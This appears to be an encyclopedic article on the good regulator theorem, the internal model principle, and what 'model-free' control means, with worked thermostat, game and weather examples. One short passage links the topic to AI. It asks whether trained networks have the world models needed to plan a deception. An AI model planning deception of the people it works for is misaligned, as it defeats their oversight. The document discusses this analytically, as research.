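# The good regulator theorem, the internal model principle and the limits of model-free control

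## Control by feedback, and what "model" can mean

Control theory is the study of how to make a system behave in a wanted way by acting on it. Cybernetics, which developed alongside it in the 1940s, studies control and communication in machines and animals. Two results from these fields concern whether good control requires a model. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published the good regulator theorem, claiming that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In 1975 and 1976 Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the internal model principle. Roughly, it holds that a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a class of disturbances if it is to cancel them completely and keep doing so when the equipment differs a little from its specification. The word "model" has a different meaning in each result. People often cite the two results as proof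 that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them, but whether they prove this depends heavily on what counts as a model.

### A room, a heater and a thermostat

A regulator, or controller, is the part of a system that acts to keep some outcome in a wanted range. The thing it controls is the plant. In a heated room, the outcome is the temperature, the plant is the room and its heater, and the controller is the thermostat's switching logic. Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* opens with the example of a house on a cold morning. It is 50 °F outside, and the thermostat is set to 55 °F until 6 a.m., then to 65 °F. The furnace turns on, runs until the room is slightly too warm, shuts off, and turns on again once the room is slightly too cool. The temperature then oscillates around 65 °F until the setting changes.

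Error feedback is control driven by the measured gap between the actual and the desired outcome. A thermostat works this way, so it needs no data on the weather, the thickness of the walls or the power of the furnace.

A disturbance is an outside influence that pushes the outcome away from where it should be, such as cold air outside or an open door. Control theorists group the sources of disturbances into an exosystem, which *Nonlinear Internal Models for Output Regulation* (Byrnes and Isidori) defines as the fixed autonomous system that generates the disturbances to reject or the trajectories to follow. "Autonomous" means that nothing acts back on it. For example, the heater has no effect on the weather that cools the room. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) maps a home thermostat onto this scheme and includes the owner's timetable of temperature settings in the exosystem, since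 that too comes from outside.

Some invented numbers show how far feedback can go. Suppose the room loses 100 watts for every degree Celsius by which it is warmer than the outdoors. It is 5 °C outside and the owner wants 20 °C, so holding that temperature takes 1,500 watts. Replace the on/off switch with a proportional controller, which sets the heater's power in proportion to the error, at 400 watts per degree. The room settles at the temperature T where heat in equals heat out:

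400 × (20 − T) = 100 × (T − 5), so T = 17 °C.

The temperature settles three degrees below the 20 °C target. It can't stay at 20 °C because the error there would be zero, and so would the heating. Raising the gain to 1,400 watts per degree narrows the gap to one degree but doesn't close it. The gain also can't be raised indefinitely. Pearson's chapter gives the example of a public-address amplifier that picks up its own loudspeakers and squeals when turned up too far.

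The usual cure is integral action. The controller keeps a running total of the error over time and adds a term in proportion to that total:

heater power = K₁ × error + K₂ × (error summed over time).

While the room is below 20 °C the total grows, and it can stop changing only when the error is zero. By then the stored total supplies all 1,500 watts. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the companion page to a textbook on feedback, likewise states that proportional action alone does not force the error to zero, while integral action does so in the steady state. Control theorists call this exact regulation, meaning that the error goes to zero over time instead of just staying small. It is also robust, so it still works despite small errors in what is assumed about the plant. If the walls actually lose 120 watts per degree, the same controller still settles at 20 °C, with a stored total worth 1,800 watts.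 As Ruffini notes, an ordinary on/off thermostat has no integrator and typically cycles within a band indefinitely instead of settling.

A feedforward controller measures the disturbance and acts before the outcome has changed. With an outdoor thermometer, it could set the heater to 100 × (20 − outdoor temperature) watts, and the heater would respond to a cold front before the room began to cool. But the 100 is a fact about the plant that someone has to supply. If a window is ajar and the true loss is 120 watts per degree, the room settles at 17.5 °C when it is 5 °C outside, and nothing in a pure feedforward scheme corrects the error. Feedforward therefore explicitly uses a model of the plant. Feedback seems to work without one, and the theorems bear on whether it really does.

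### Policies, planning and world models

Researchers in artificial intelligence describe the same loop in terms of a policy, the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) gives the general form, in which the policy takes the task and the whole history of observations and actions as input and returns a probability for each possible action. A thermostat's policy can be written in about one line. If the thermostat has a dial, its policy is goal-conditioned, meaning that it also takes a goal as input and acts differently for different goals.

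A world model predicts the next state of the environment from its present state and the action taken. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define it as any approximation, with bounded error, of the environment's transition function: the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. For the room, if 1,000 watts for an hour adds one degree, a serviceable world model is

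next hour's T = T + 0.1 × (outdoor temperature − T) + power / 1,000.

Planning, or search, means choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of several candidates. Suppose it is 3 a.m., the room is at 14 °C, the heater can deliver 3,000 watts and the owner wants 20 °C by six. Running the equation forward three steps predicts 19.7 °C at six if the heater runs at full power from three, and 17.3 °C if it runs at full power from four, so the planner starts the heater at three. A common engineering version, model predictive control, carries out only the first step of the best plan, then measures again and replans.

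An on/off thermostat follows a rule that turns a temperature into a switch position, but it can't predict the result of a hypothetical action. A world model in the narrow sense can make such predictions. The term also has many looser uses, and Zhu calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous". People apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and one can regard even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world.

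### Two uses of "model-free"

In control engineering, "model-free" usually describes something the designer does without. Fliess and Join (2013), in *Model-free control*, abandon any good global model of the plant and put a very small local one in its place:

dy/dt = F + αu.

Here y is the outcome, u is the control action, α is a constant that the engineer picks by trial and error, and F is a single quantity that lumps together everything else. In the room, F would cover heat loss, wind and open doors. The controller keeps re-estimating F from the last short stretch of measurements and sets u to cancel it. If y* is the desired path of y and e = y − y* is the error, the control action is u = (dy*/dt − F − Ke)/α. Substituting this into the first equation cancels F and leaves de/dt = −Ke, so for positive K the error decays exponentially, provided the estimate of F is good. This "model-free"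 controller therefore does contain a model, but one that is valid only briefly and has to be constantly updated. Fliess and Join concede that other engineers use the phrase quite differently, for anything from classic feedback controllers to neural networks. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) draws a related distinction between indirect methods, which build a model from data and design the controller from it, and direct methods, which go from past data to control actions without explicitly defining a model.

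In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward by trial and error, "model-free" describes the training method. Model-based methods first estimate the transition probabilities and rewards, then plan with the estimate. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that model-free methods learn policies and values directly. A value is the total reward expected from a state, or from taking an action in that state. The same work also gives a test based on memory, under which an algorithm is model-free if it needs much less memory than the full model. For a learning thermostat with 30 possible room temperatures and two heater settings, a full table of transition probabilities has 30 × 2 × 30 = 1,800 entries, while a table of action values has 30 × 2 = 60.

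Even as a description of training, "model-free" has no sharp boundary. Many model-free methods keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions that they continue to learn from, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) notes that updating values from this store resembles planning with an implicit model. More importantly, the term doesn't specify what the trained agent contains.

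The question matters for AI because of that gap. A trained network may act by feedback and habit, turning observations into actions without any visible search. Such a network may lack what it would need to plan, and therefore to plan a deception, which requires choosing an action for its predicted effect on someone else. Or it may have what planning requires anyway. Richens and colleagues cite mounting evidence that model-free agents may learn implicit world models, and *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents which learn accurate values for a rich enough set of goals encode a world model.

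### Five things "the controller has a model" can mean

Control theory, biology, neuroscience and AI all use the word "model". In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) consider it unclear whether the word always refers to the same formal concept. It is used in at least five senses.

1. The controller's actions are a function of the system's state. This is the sense closest to Conant and Ashby's. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, describe it as a mapping from the system to the regulator, under which the regulator behaves like a coarse-grained version of the thing it regulates. Example: a switch that is on below 20 °C and off otherwise sorts every possible temperature into two bins.

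2. The controller reproduces the dynamics of the disturbance. This is what "internal model" means in the internal model principle, and the thing modelled is the exosystem. The principle does not require a copy of the room. Example: an integrator, whose stored total stays put when the error is zero, matches an outdoor temperature that stays put; if the outdoor temperature rises and falls in a daily sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator with a 24-hour period.

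3. The controller shares information with the system. Ruffini makes this precise with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The regulator contains a model of the world if the shortest description of the world gets shorter once the regulator is given. Example: an installer has matched a thermostat's switching band to how quickly the room cools, so anyone who reads the band off the device learns something about the room.

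4. An observer can attribute beliefs to the controller. Virgo and colleagues use a belief map, which assigns to each internal state of the controller a set of environment states that the observer takes it to believe possible. These sets must change over time as a consistent reasoner's would, though the reasoner may forget things. Example: an observer can interpret a thermostat that keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C as believing, in each state it enters, that the temperature lies somewhere in that range. The requirement is weak enough that a doorstop meets it, with one state and one belief that never changes.

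5. The controller holds a world model that predicts the effects of actions. Example: the hourly equation for the room, which yields a forecast for any heater setting, including settings that nobody has tried.

A device can have a model in some of these senses and lack it in others. An on/off thermostat shares information with the room by Ruffini's definition, and an observer can attribute beliefs to it. Its switch position follows the temperature only roughly, because a real thermostat turns on at a slightly lower temperature than it turns off, and between the two the heater may be in either state. But the thermostat has no integrator, so it contains no copy of even the simplest exosystem, and it cannot forecast anything.

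Adding integral action lets the controller reproduce a constant disturbance, but its output is no longer even approximately a function of the room's temperature. With the room steady at 20 °C, it delivers 1,500 watts when the outside temperature is 5 °C and 3,000 watts when it is −10 °C. The stored total that makes this possible records how much heat the room needs in the present weather. That number alone is of little use for planning, because it doesn't determine how fast the room would cool with the heater off.

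## Conant and Ashby's theorem of 1970, and what its proof shows

In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) tried to prove that designing the best regulator requires modelling the system it regulates. Researchers were then modelling the air traffic around New York and the hormone balance of pregnant sheep, mostly in the hope that a model would help, but a sceptical sponsor could still think that some other method was better. The proof is short and essentially sound, but it establishes something much weaker than the title, and most of the later argument about the theorem stems from that difference.

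### The setup

Conant and Ashby begin with a scheme from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950), which they illustrate with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances D are whatever varies from shot to shot, such as the angle of the bird's flight, the wind, the light and the hunter's posture. The system events S are everything that happens to the bird and gun outside the hunter's brain, and the regulator events R are what happens inside it. Together, S and R produce an outcome in Z, the set of all possible outcomes. The hits form G, the subset of good outcomes. A regulator is good if the outcome is in G whatever the disturbance.

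The proof uses only part of this. It has a system event S, which occurs with fixed probabilities p(S), and a regulator event R. A rule ψ (the Greek letter psi) determines the outcome from the two:

Z = ψ(R, S).

A regulator is then just a table of conditional probabilities, p(R|S), listing how often it makes each response to each system event, and D and G no longer appear in the description.

In place of G, Conant and Ashby judge success by the entropy of the outcome, which measures how spread out its probabilities are:

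H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over all outcomes z.

A certain outcome has an entropy of 0 bits, a fair coin flip has 1 bit, and three equally likely outcomes have log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible given ψ and p(S). Conant and Ashby also considered the root-mean-square error, a standard measure of average deviation. They chose entropy because it still works when one can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. Its drawback is that it depends only on the probabilities of the outcomes, not on which outcomes are desirable.

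### The proof

The main step is the lemma that an optimal regulator never responds to the same event in ways that lead to different outcomes. Suppose that when event s occurs, the regulator sometimes plays r₁, which gives outcome z₁, and sometimes r₂, which gives z₂. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other changes the probabilities of z₁ and z₂ by equal and opposite amounts, and the shift can go in whichever direction makes them more unequal. Making two probabilities more unequal while their sum stays fixed always lowers the entropy, so the regulator wasn't optimal.

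An optimal regulator may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome. If it always uses the same one of those responses for each s, the outcome and H(Z) stay the same. The table p(R|S) then contains only ones and zeros, which makes it a mapping h from S to R. Conant and Ashby call the result the simplest optimal regulator, and their theorem is that its responses are a function of the system's events. They call it a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

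For convenience they also assume that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes. The lemma doesn't need this.

The same result follows more quickly from the fact that H(Z) is a concave function of the table p(R|S). A concave function over the set of all such tables reaches its minimum at a corner, where every entry is zero or one. This is an instance of a familiar fact about optimisation, that someone who already knows the situation gains nothing by choosing at random, and the argument does not involve models in the usual sense.

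### Two small games

Let S be 0, 1 or 2, each with probability one third, and let the regulator respond with 0, 1 or 2.

In the first game, Z is the remainder when S + R is divided by 3. If the regulator always plays 0, then Z = S and the entropy is 1.585 bits. If it plays R = −S (modulo 3), answering 0 with 0, 1 with 2 and 2 with 1, then Z is always 0 and the entropy is 0 bits. To illustrate the lemma, suppose the regulator plays this way except when S = 0, when it flips a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1. Now Z is 0 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/6, so the entropy is 0.65 bits. Weighting the coin three to one in favour of 0 lowers the entropy to 0.41 bits, and always playing 0 when S = 0 lowers it to 0 bits.

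The word "model" is somewhat justified here because the three responses are all different, so anyone who sees R can work out S. But the regulator is only a table with three entries, and it can't predict which S will come next. The entries also depend on the rule as much as on the system. If the rule were S − R instead, the best response would be R = S, and the regulator would copy its input.

In the second game the rule is multiplication, Z = S × R. If the regulator plays 0 every time, Z is always 0 and its entropy is 0 bits, the lowest possible. This regulator doesn't need to observe S, so a switch stuck in one position could do its job. Its response carries no information about S. But a constant function is still a mapping from S to R, so the stuck switch is a model of the system by Conant and Ashby's definition.

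Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes the same point with the example of a golfer. S is the position of the hole, and R is the angle of the putter, which can be anywhere from 60 to 120 degrees. The green slopes so that the ball always rolls in. The simplest regulator holds the putter at an arbitrary fixed angle, such as 63 degrees. This succeeds every time, and the angle is trivially a function of the hole's position. Thobani sees no interesting sense in which the regulator models that position.

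In the multiplication game, when S = 0 the product is 0 whatever the regulator does. So a regulator that plays 0 when S is 1 or 2 and picks a response at random when S = 0 is also optimal. Its responses carry about 0.46 bits of information about S, because a response of 1 or 2 reveals that S was 0. Conant and Ashby's simplicity requirement excludes this regulator as unnecessarily complex but admits the stuck switch, which carries no information about S. Their criterion therefore rules out unnecessary randomness without requiring the regulator's responses to carry information about the system.

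Ashby's older law of requisite variety explains why the two games differ. In its usual short form, the law says that a controller must have at least as much variety as the thing it controls (Gershenson, 2014). Ashby discusses it in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications* (1991, reprinted from a 1958 article). In the addition game, the three system events lead to three different outcomes under any fixed response, so each outcome can arise from at most one event per response. A regulator with k responses that faces n events must therefore leave at least n/k different outcomes. To hold Z constant against three events, it needs three responses. With only 0 and 1 available, it can at best steer two of the events to the same outcome, which leaves Z with 0.92 bits of entropy.

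Multiplication is an exception because a single response, 0, sends every event to the same outcome. The short statement of the law of requisite variety omits this exception. Where the exception doesn't arise, the law implies more about the regulator than the 1970 theorem does. A regulator that holds the outcome perfectly constant must respond differently to every event, so its responses identify the event.

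The version with two responses also shows that the best mapping can depend on how often each event occurs, because the regulator does best when the two most common events lead to the same outcome. It should answer event 1 with response 0 if events 0 and 1 are the most common, but with response 1 if events 1 and 2 are, even though the rule of the game is the same. Conant and Ashby note that if the frequencies drift slowly, the best mapping drifts with them, and they call the result a time-varying model.

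### From the title to the theorem

Conant and Ashby state their conclusion several times in the paper, at quite different strengths.

| Part of the paper | Which regulators | Relation to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Every good one | Is a model of it |
| Abstract | Any that is as successful and as simple as possible | Is isomorphic with it |
| Theorem | The simplest optimal one | Its responses are a function of the system's events |
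| Discussion | Successful ones, in a very wide class | Someone must have built a sufficiently similar model, deliberately or not |

Even for the regulators the theorem covers, the abstract overstates the result by claiming an isomorphism. An isomorphism is one-to-one, but the theorem's mapping can send many system events to the same response, or all of them, as in the multiplication game.

Conant and Ashby admit that some optimal regulators are not models, but they write that all of these are unnecessarily complex. Thobani objects that the proof shows only that if a good regulator exists, then a good regulator without randomness also exists. He also doubts that "simplest" is the right word for such a regulator, because it might take more work to design and build than one with a little noise. The theorem also doesn't cover regulators that are good but not optimal, which presumably include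 nearly all real ones.

Conant and Ashby also knew that "model" was a slippery word. They considered a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated heights, and a subway map on which only the connections are right, and found no natural boundary between models and other things. They looked to mathematics for a stricter notion, but found that "isomorphism" had about as many definitions as "model". They acknowledged the suspicion that an author could assert almost anything, including their title, and "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions". They answered that one case was distinctive enough to deserve its own statement, but that case is so permissive that it does little to dispel the suspicion.

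The mathematical physicist John Baez got stuck trying to work through Conant and Ashby's paper for a 2016 blog post, *The Internal Model Principle*. He complained that they used basic mathematical notation in nonstandard ways and never clearly stated their hypotheses and conclusion. He looked for someone who had already worked out what they meant, and eventually offered his own guess at the core of the theorem.

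Wentworth (2021), an AI alignment researcher, was harsher. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, he called it possibly "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" on a mathematics paper. One of his complaints is about the regulator's input. Conant and Ashby introduce a regulator that receives information about the disturbance, which may be incomplete. Their proof then uses p(R|S), where the regulator receives the exact system event, and they don't mention that this is a different problem. When S is the input, it is unremarkable that the output is a function of S. As Wentworth points out, the identity function, which returns whatever it receives, would count as a model of an arbitrarily complicated system.

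Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby probably had a better theorem in mind, in which the regulator sees some data X from which it could work out S exactly. The same proof then shows that a noise-free optimal regulator behaves just like one that first reconstructs S from X and then acts on S alone. This result is more interesting, but it describes only the regulator's behaviour and leaves its mechanism open. For example, the feedforward heater controller from the previous section, which sets its power from an outdoor thermometer, could calculate the room's heat loss and supply that much heat. It could also behave identically by looking up the wattage in a printed table, without calculating anything about the room. Wentworth went on to prove a version in which the regulator has to store something that deserves to be called a model. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2025)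 also covers the case of incomplete knowledge.

By 2025 the criticism had appeared in the research literature. Virgo and colleagues state that Conant and Ashby's paper "doesn't strictly succeed, even in its own terms" in showing what its title claims, and credit Baez and Wentworth with noticing this earlier.

### Low entropy and good outcomes

A reader of Wentworth's post raised a different problem. A regulator can minimise entropy by making sure that things go badly. In a city whose streets fill with garbage unless someone intervenes, a regulator that tries to clean them will sometimes fail because of chance events, while one that does nothing is certain to leave them full of garbage. If cleaning worked on 70% of days, to take an invented figure, the outcome would have an entropy of 0.88 bits. Doing nothing gives 0 bits, so it is optimal by the definition in the proof.

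The addition game has a milder form of the same problem. Playing R = −S holds Z at 0, and playing R = 1 − S holds it at 1. Z has zero entropy in both cases, so minimizing entropy doesn't favor either policy.

Another reader replied that Conant and Ashby had explicitly defined "good" as good at keeping the outcome regular. That is true, but they opened with the set G of good outcomes, and hardly anyone who quotes the title has entropy in mind. Thobani reports a reviewer's more sympathetic suggestion that Conant and Ashby may have thought the hard part was confining the outcome to a narrow range, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice. This works for a thermostat with a dial but not for the garbage, because there the only outcome the regulator can guarantee is the bad one.

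Wentworth defended the use of entropy by arguing that any problem about utility (a number for how desirable an outcome is) can be recoded as one about entropy, as long as utility has an upper limit. Wentworth first subtracts a constant so that every utility is negative, then attaches −U coin flips to each outcome with utility U and treats the record of the flips as the new outcome. A biased coin handles fractions. Worse outcomes then come with more randomness, so minimising entropy favours better ones.

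For the city, let clean streets have a utility of −1 and dirty streets −4. Cleaning produces 1.9 coin flips on average, plus 0.88 bits of uncertainty about which outcome occurs, totaling 2.78 bits. Doing nothing produces 4 bits, so cleaning is now the better choice, as it should be.

Another reader noticed that, because of the extra 0.88 bits, minimising the total is not quite the same as maximising expected utility. If dirty streets have a utility of −2, cleaning is still better on average (−1.3 against −2), but its total entropy is 2.18 bits, against 2 bits for doing nothing. Multiplying all the utilities by a large number shrinks the problem. The reader showed that removing it entirely requires adding a correction to each outcome's utility that depends on the outcome's probability, which the regulator is changing.

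The recoding makes entropy a less arbitrary measure of success than it looks, but it can't repair the 1970 proof, which requires S and R to determine the outcome completely. The added coin flips are random even when both S and R are known. Wentworth conceded this in the same exchange.

### Regulation by error and regulation by cause

Conant and Ashby call error feedback a primitive and demonstrably inferior method. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain generates more heat once the cow's blood has cooled. They say this mechanism is only a reserve in practice. When ice-cold air hits the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds in advance, so the brain's temperature rises without dipping first. What they call regulation by cause uses information about the disturbance, as the feedforward heater controller does, and can in principle be perfect. They argue from Conant's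 earlier work on information that regulation by error must always leave some variation in the outcome. This is too strong as a general claim about feedback, at least once an initial error has died away, because the heater with integral action settles at exactly 20 °C in steady weather.

Conant and Ashby say that the rest of their paper is about regulation by cause, but after the proof they write that the theorem applies equally well to regulation by error, since the proof doesn't specify the inputs to S and R. This is formally correct but adds little, because in their diagram of error control, information about the disturbance reaches the regulator only through S, so S is already the regulator's input. Wentworth remarked in the discussion of his post that the theorem's content is trivial for feedback control.

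In the diagram of regulation by cause, the system and the regulator respond separately to the same disturbance. Conant and Ashby consider the modelling stronger here, because two devices with a common input then have matching outputs:

ρ(i) = h(σ(i)) for every input i,

where σ is the system's response to the input and ρ is the regulator's. That does sound more like one thing modelling another. But h can still be a constant, and then ρ is the same for every input.

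The proof also doesn't include a loop over time, in which today's response changes tomorrow's system event. Conant and Ashby note that defining the variables to include earlier events allows for memory. Even so, the theorem covers an ordinary on/off thermostat only if no available controller could keep the temperature less spread out. It therefore can't settle whether the thermostat contains a model.

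### The brain, and the career of a slogan

Conant and Ashby had large ambitions for the result, especially for the study of the brain. They wrote that a designer of regulators could now start by building a model without fearing that someone would judge the work useless. The abstract states as a corollary that a brain must learn by forming models of its environment if it is to regulate successfully and efficiently for survival, and the discussion repeats that the brain "must" model its environment. The discussion also compares the brain to the heart. Engineers who understand pumps know what a heart should do and can measure how well it does it, and Conant and Ashby thought the theorem would let neurologists assess the brain in the same way.

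The proof doesn't show that brains must build models of their environment. It involves no learning, only a comparison of a given table p(R|S) with other tables. Brains don't receive the exact state of the world as an input, and they are unlikely to be optimal. Even for a brain that met every condition, the theorem would show only that its responses were a function of events, which is also true of a reflex. The brain may well build such models, but the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

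The paper's title is much better known than its proof. By late 2024 the paper had more than 1,700 citations. Thobani lists works in psychology, neuroscience and robotics that use the theorem to support internal models. One is a 2013 article by Seligman, Railton, Baumeister and Sripada, who conclude that to regulate its interactions with the environment, the brain "must build and use a model of that environment". Thobani notes that they mean a representation that supports expectations about the future and the simulation of possible futures. This is close to a world model in the sense relevant to planning, and the stuck switch has no such representation. In a 2020 paper of advice for new graduate students in robotics, Atkeson cites the theorem together with the internal model principle as showing that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

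Virgo and colleagues also trace the theorem's influence to some work that treats models as compulsory, based on the free energy principle, a theory on which organisms maintain themselves by keeping their sensory surprise low. They find it ironic that Ashby's book *Design for a Brain* also helped to inspire research on artificial life, where researchers have built many agents that look like counterexamples because they perform their tasks with no apparent internal model.

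The Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, included Conant and Ashby's paper in a collection of the field's foundational papers, with a retrospective by the physicist James Crutchfield. In *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield interprets the paper in light of later work on nonlinear dynamics and information theory, and presents today's research on complex systems as a revival and extension of cybernetics.

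Engineers seem to have paid less attention. In *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, a graduate student at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where Ashby had worked, describes asking a friend and a teacher in electrical engineering about the internal model principle. Neither recognised the name. When the student explained the idea, the teacher called it trivial and said that this was probably why nobody knew it. The student admits that the sample was skewed.

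## Repaired versions: partial information and limited memory

Conant and Ashby's proof gives the regulator the exact state of the system, and their definition counts even a switch stuck in one position as a model. Later writers have repaired both faults. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth gives the regulator only partial evidence about the system, then adds a memory that it must fill before it receives its task. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the partial-evidence result to entropy, Conant and Ashby's measure of success. Of these theorems, only the one with a memory constrains what is inside the regulator.

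### Three weather reports

Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be rainy or dry. Three stations each send a report, and each report is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. In the notation of the theorems, the weather is the system state S, and the string of three reports is X, the evidence the regulator receives. The posterior P(S|X) is the probability of each state given the reports.

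A report of rain multiplies the odds of rain by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and a report of dry weather divides them by 4. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* works through a single such report, which moves the probability of rain from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2. From the same starting point, three reports of rain give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 64/65, while two reports of rain and one of dry weather give odds of 4 to 1. The eight possible strings of three reports produce only four posteriors, because the posterior depends only on how many of the reports are of rain.

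| Reports of rain | Number of strings | How often this happens | Probability of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 26% | 0.985 |
| 2 | 3 | 24% | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 24% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 1 | 26% | 0.015 |

### Acting on the posterior

Wentworth replaces entropy with expected utility. Write U(r, s) for the average utility of the outcome when the regulator responds with r and the state is s. After evidence x, its expected utility is

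Σ P(r|x) × P(s|x) × U(r, s), summed over all responses r and states s.

The overall score is the average of this quantity over all x. The response to one x does not affect the score for another, so the best policy maximises the sum separately for each. Apart from P(r|x), which the policy sets, the sum depends on the evidence x only through the posterior P(s|x). A response that is best for one piece of evidence is therefore best for any other with the same posterior. If several responses tie, a regulator could still use different ones for the same posterior. Wentworth excludes this as unnecessary complexity, much as Conant and Ashby excluded randomness. The simplest optimal regulator's response is then a function of the posterior. Conant and Ashby's assumption of perfect information is the special case in which every posterior puts probability 1 on a single state.

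Suppose that carrying an umbrella costs 1 and getting wet costs 3. The umbrella is worth carrying if the probability of rain is above 1/3, which it is after two or three reports of rain. Now suppose that getting wet costs 100. The umbrella is then worth carrying if the probability is above 0.01, and even three reports of dry weather leave it at 0.015. The best regulator therefore carries an umbrella every day and can ignore the reports. Its action is still a function of the posterior, but a constant one, so this repair does not rule out the stuck switch.

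QuantEcon traces the underlying idea to the statistician David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s on comparing sources of evidence. If two sources produce the same distribution of posteriors, every Bayesian decision-maker will do equally well with either, even if the raw signals differ.

### The same result for entropy

Expected utility can be maximized separately for each x, but entropy can't always be minimized that way. Suppose the regulator's responses make the outcome certain to be a after x and b after x′. Each case alone has zero entropy, but if x and x′ are equally common, the overall outcome has 1 bit of entropy. The best response to one piece of evidence can therefore depend on how the regulator responds to the others. Wentworth wasn't sure that the result held for entropy.

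Harwood proved that it does. Suppose that after evidence x₀ a regulator plays response A with probability q and response B otherwise, and hold its behaviour after all other evidence fixed. Let Q_A be the overall distribution of outcomes if it always played A after x₀, and Q_B the distribution if it always played B. The actual distribution is the mixture

P(Z) = q × Q_A(Z) + (1 − q) × Q_B(Z).

Entropy is concave, so a mixture has at least the average entropy of its parts, and strictly more if the parts differ. If Q_A and Q_B differ, at least one of them therefore has lower entropy than the mixture, and the regulator would do better not to randomise. If they are the same, randomising makes no difference to the entropy, and Harwood excludes it as unnecessary. In both cases, a good regulator's response is a function of X.

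A similar argument extends the result from X to the posterior. If x₁ and x₂ have the same posterior, any given response leads to the same distribution of outcomes after either. Playing A after x₁ and B after x₂ is then equivalent to not distinguishing x₁ from x₂ and choosing between A and B at random. This never gives lower entropy than always playing the better of the two.

For example, suppose the regulator announces "rain" or "dry", and let Z be whether the announcement is right. If it always announces the majority view, it is right 89.6% of the time and Z has an entropy of 0.48 bits. If it makes an exception and announces "dry" for the string dry-rain-rain, but still announces "rain" for rain-dry-rain, which has the same posterior, it is right 84.8% of the time and the entropy rises to 0.61 bits.

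Unlike the 1970 proof, Harwood's also allows chance to affect the outcome when S and R are known.

### Behaviour and structure

Harwood describes these theorems about partial evidence as behavioural, not structural. They relate the regulator's inputs to its outputs and allow any internal arrangement that produces those outputs. In the first umbrella problem, a device that applies Bayes' rule to the reports and compares the result with 1/3 behaves the same way as a circuit that takes a majority vote, though the circuit never calculates a probability.

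The theorems show that a good regulator is equivalent to one that computes the posterior and then forgets the original evidence, but not that it actually performs these steps. Harwood warns that the word "posterior" can mislead here because it suggests a belief that the regulator updates, while the proof requires only a conditional distribution.

Older work on optimal control left the same gap. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) credits Åström (1965) and Kaelbling and colleagues (1998) with the approach used in reinforcement learning, in which an agent that can't see the true state acts on a posterior over states. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that such results show that an optimal controller can work this way, but not that it must.

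### Storing evidence before the task is known

To get a structural result, Wentworth splits the problem into two stages. First X arrives, and the regulator keeps a summary of it, M. Then Y arrives and selects the task, which Wentworth calls the game. The regulator chooses its response R using only M and Y, and the outcome depends on R, S and Y. Y is independent of X and S, so it adds no evidence about the state S.

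The theorem has four conditions:

1. The regulator's decisions are optimal, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
2. Information arrives in at least two stages, so the regulator has to keep something from the first until it decides.
3. Memory is costly, so M holds as little information as optimal play allows.
4. The tasks are varied enough. For any two pieces of evidence with different posteriors, there is at least one task in which the best response differs.

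Under these conditions, M is isomorphic to the posterior, which means that two pieces of evidence produce the same M if and only if they produce the same posterior. In the proof, a strategy is a list of responses, one for each task that Y might select. For simplicity, Wentworth assumes that only one strategy is optimal.

Suppose first that x and x′ have the same posterior. Then each task is the same problem after x as after x′, so the same strategy is optimal. A memory that distinguished between them would hold information that makes no difference to any response, which condition 3 rules out. Therefore M(x) = M(x′).

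Suppose their posteriors differ. By condition 4, there is some task y in which the best response after x is not the best response after x′. The regulator's response can depend only on M and y. If M(x) and M(x′) were equal, it would respond the same way after both and do worse than it could have in at least one case, which condition 1 rules out. Therefore M(x) ≠ M(x′).

Wentworth argues that condition 3 can replace uniqueness when several strategies are equally good. Using different strategies for the same posterior would take extra memory, so the regulator with the smallest memory uses only one strategy for each posterior. Wentworth doesn't work this case out in full.

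Tasks that meet condition 4 always exist. If two posteriors differ, they give different probabilities to at least one state. A ticket that pays 1 if that state occurs, priced between the two probabilities, is worth buying under one posterior but not the other.

### How much the weather regulator must remember

Suppose a ticket pays 1 if it rains, and Y sets its price at 0.10, 0.50 or 0.90. The regulator should buy whenever the probability of rain is above the price. After no reports of rain, it should refuse at every price. After one, it should buy only at 0.10, after two at 0.10 or 0.50, and after three at any of the prices. M therefore needs four values, one for each strategy. They carry 2.00 bits of information, compared with 2.76 bits for the full string of reports.

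If the only price is 0.50, an even-odds bet, the regulator should buy after two or three reports of rain and refuse otherwise, so one bit of memory is enough. The positions of the prices matter more than their number. With a thousand prices between 0.2 and 0.8, one bit would still be enough, because no price would fall between 0.015 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 0.985.

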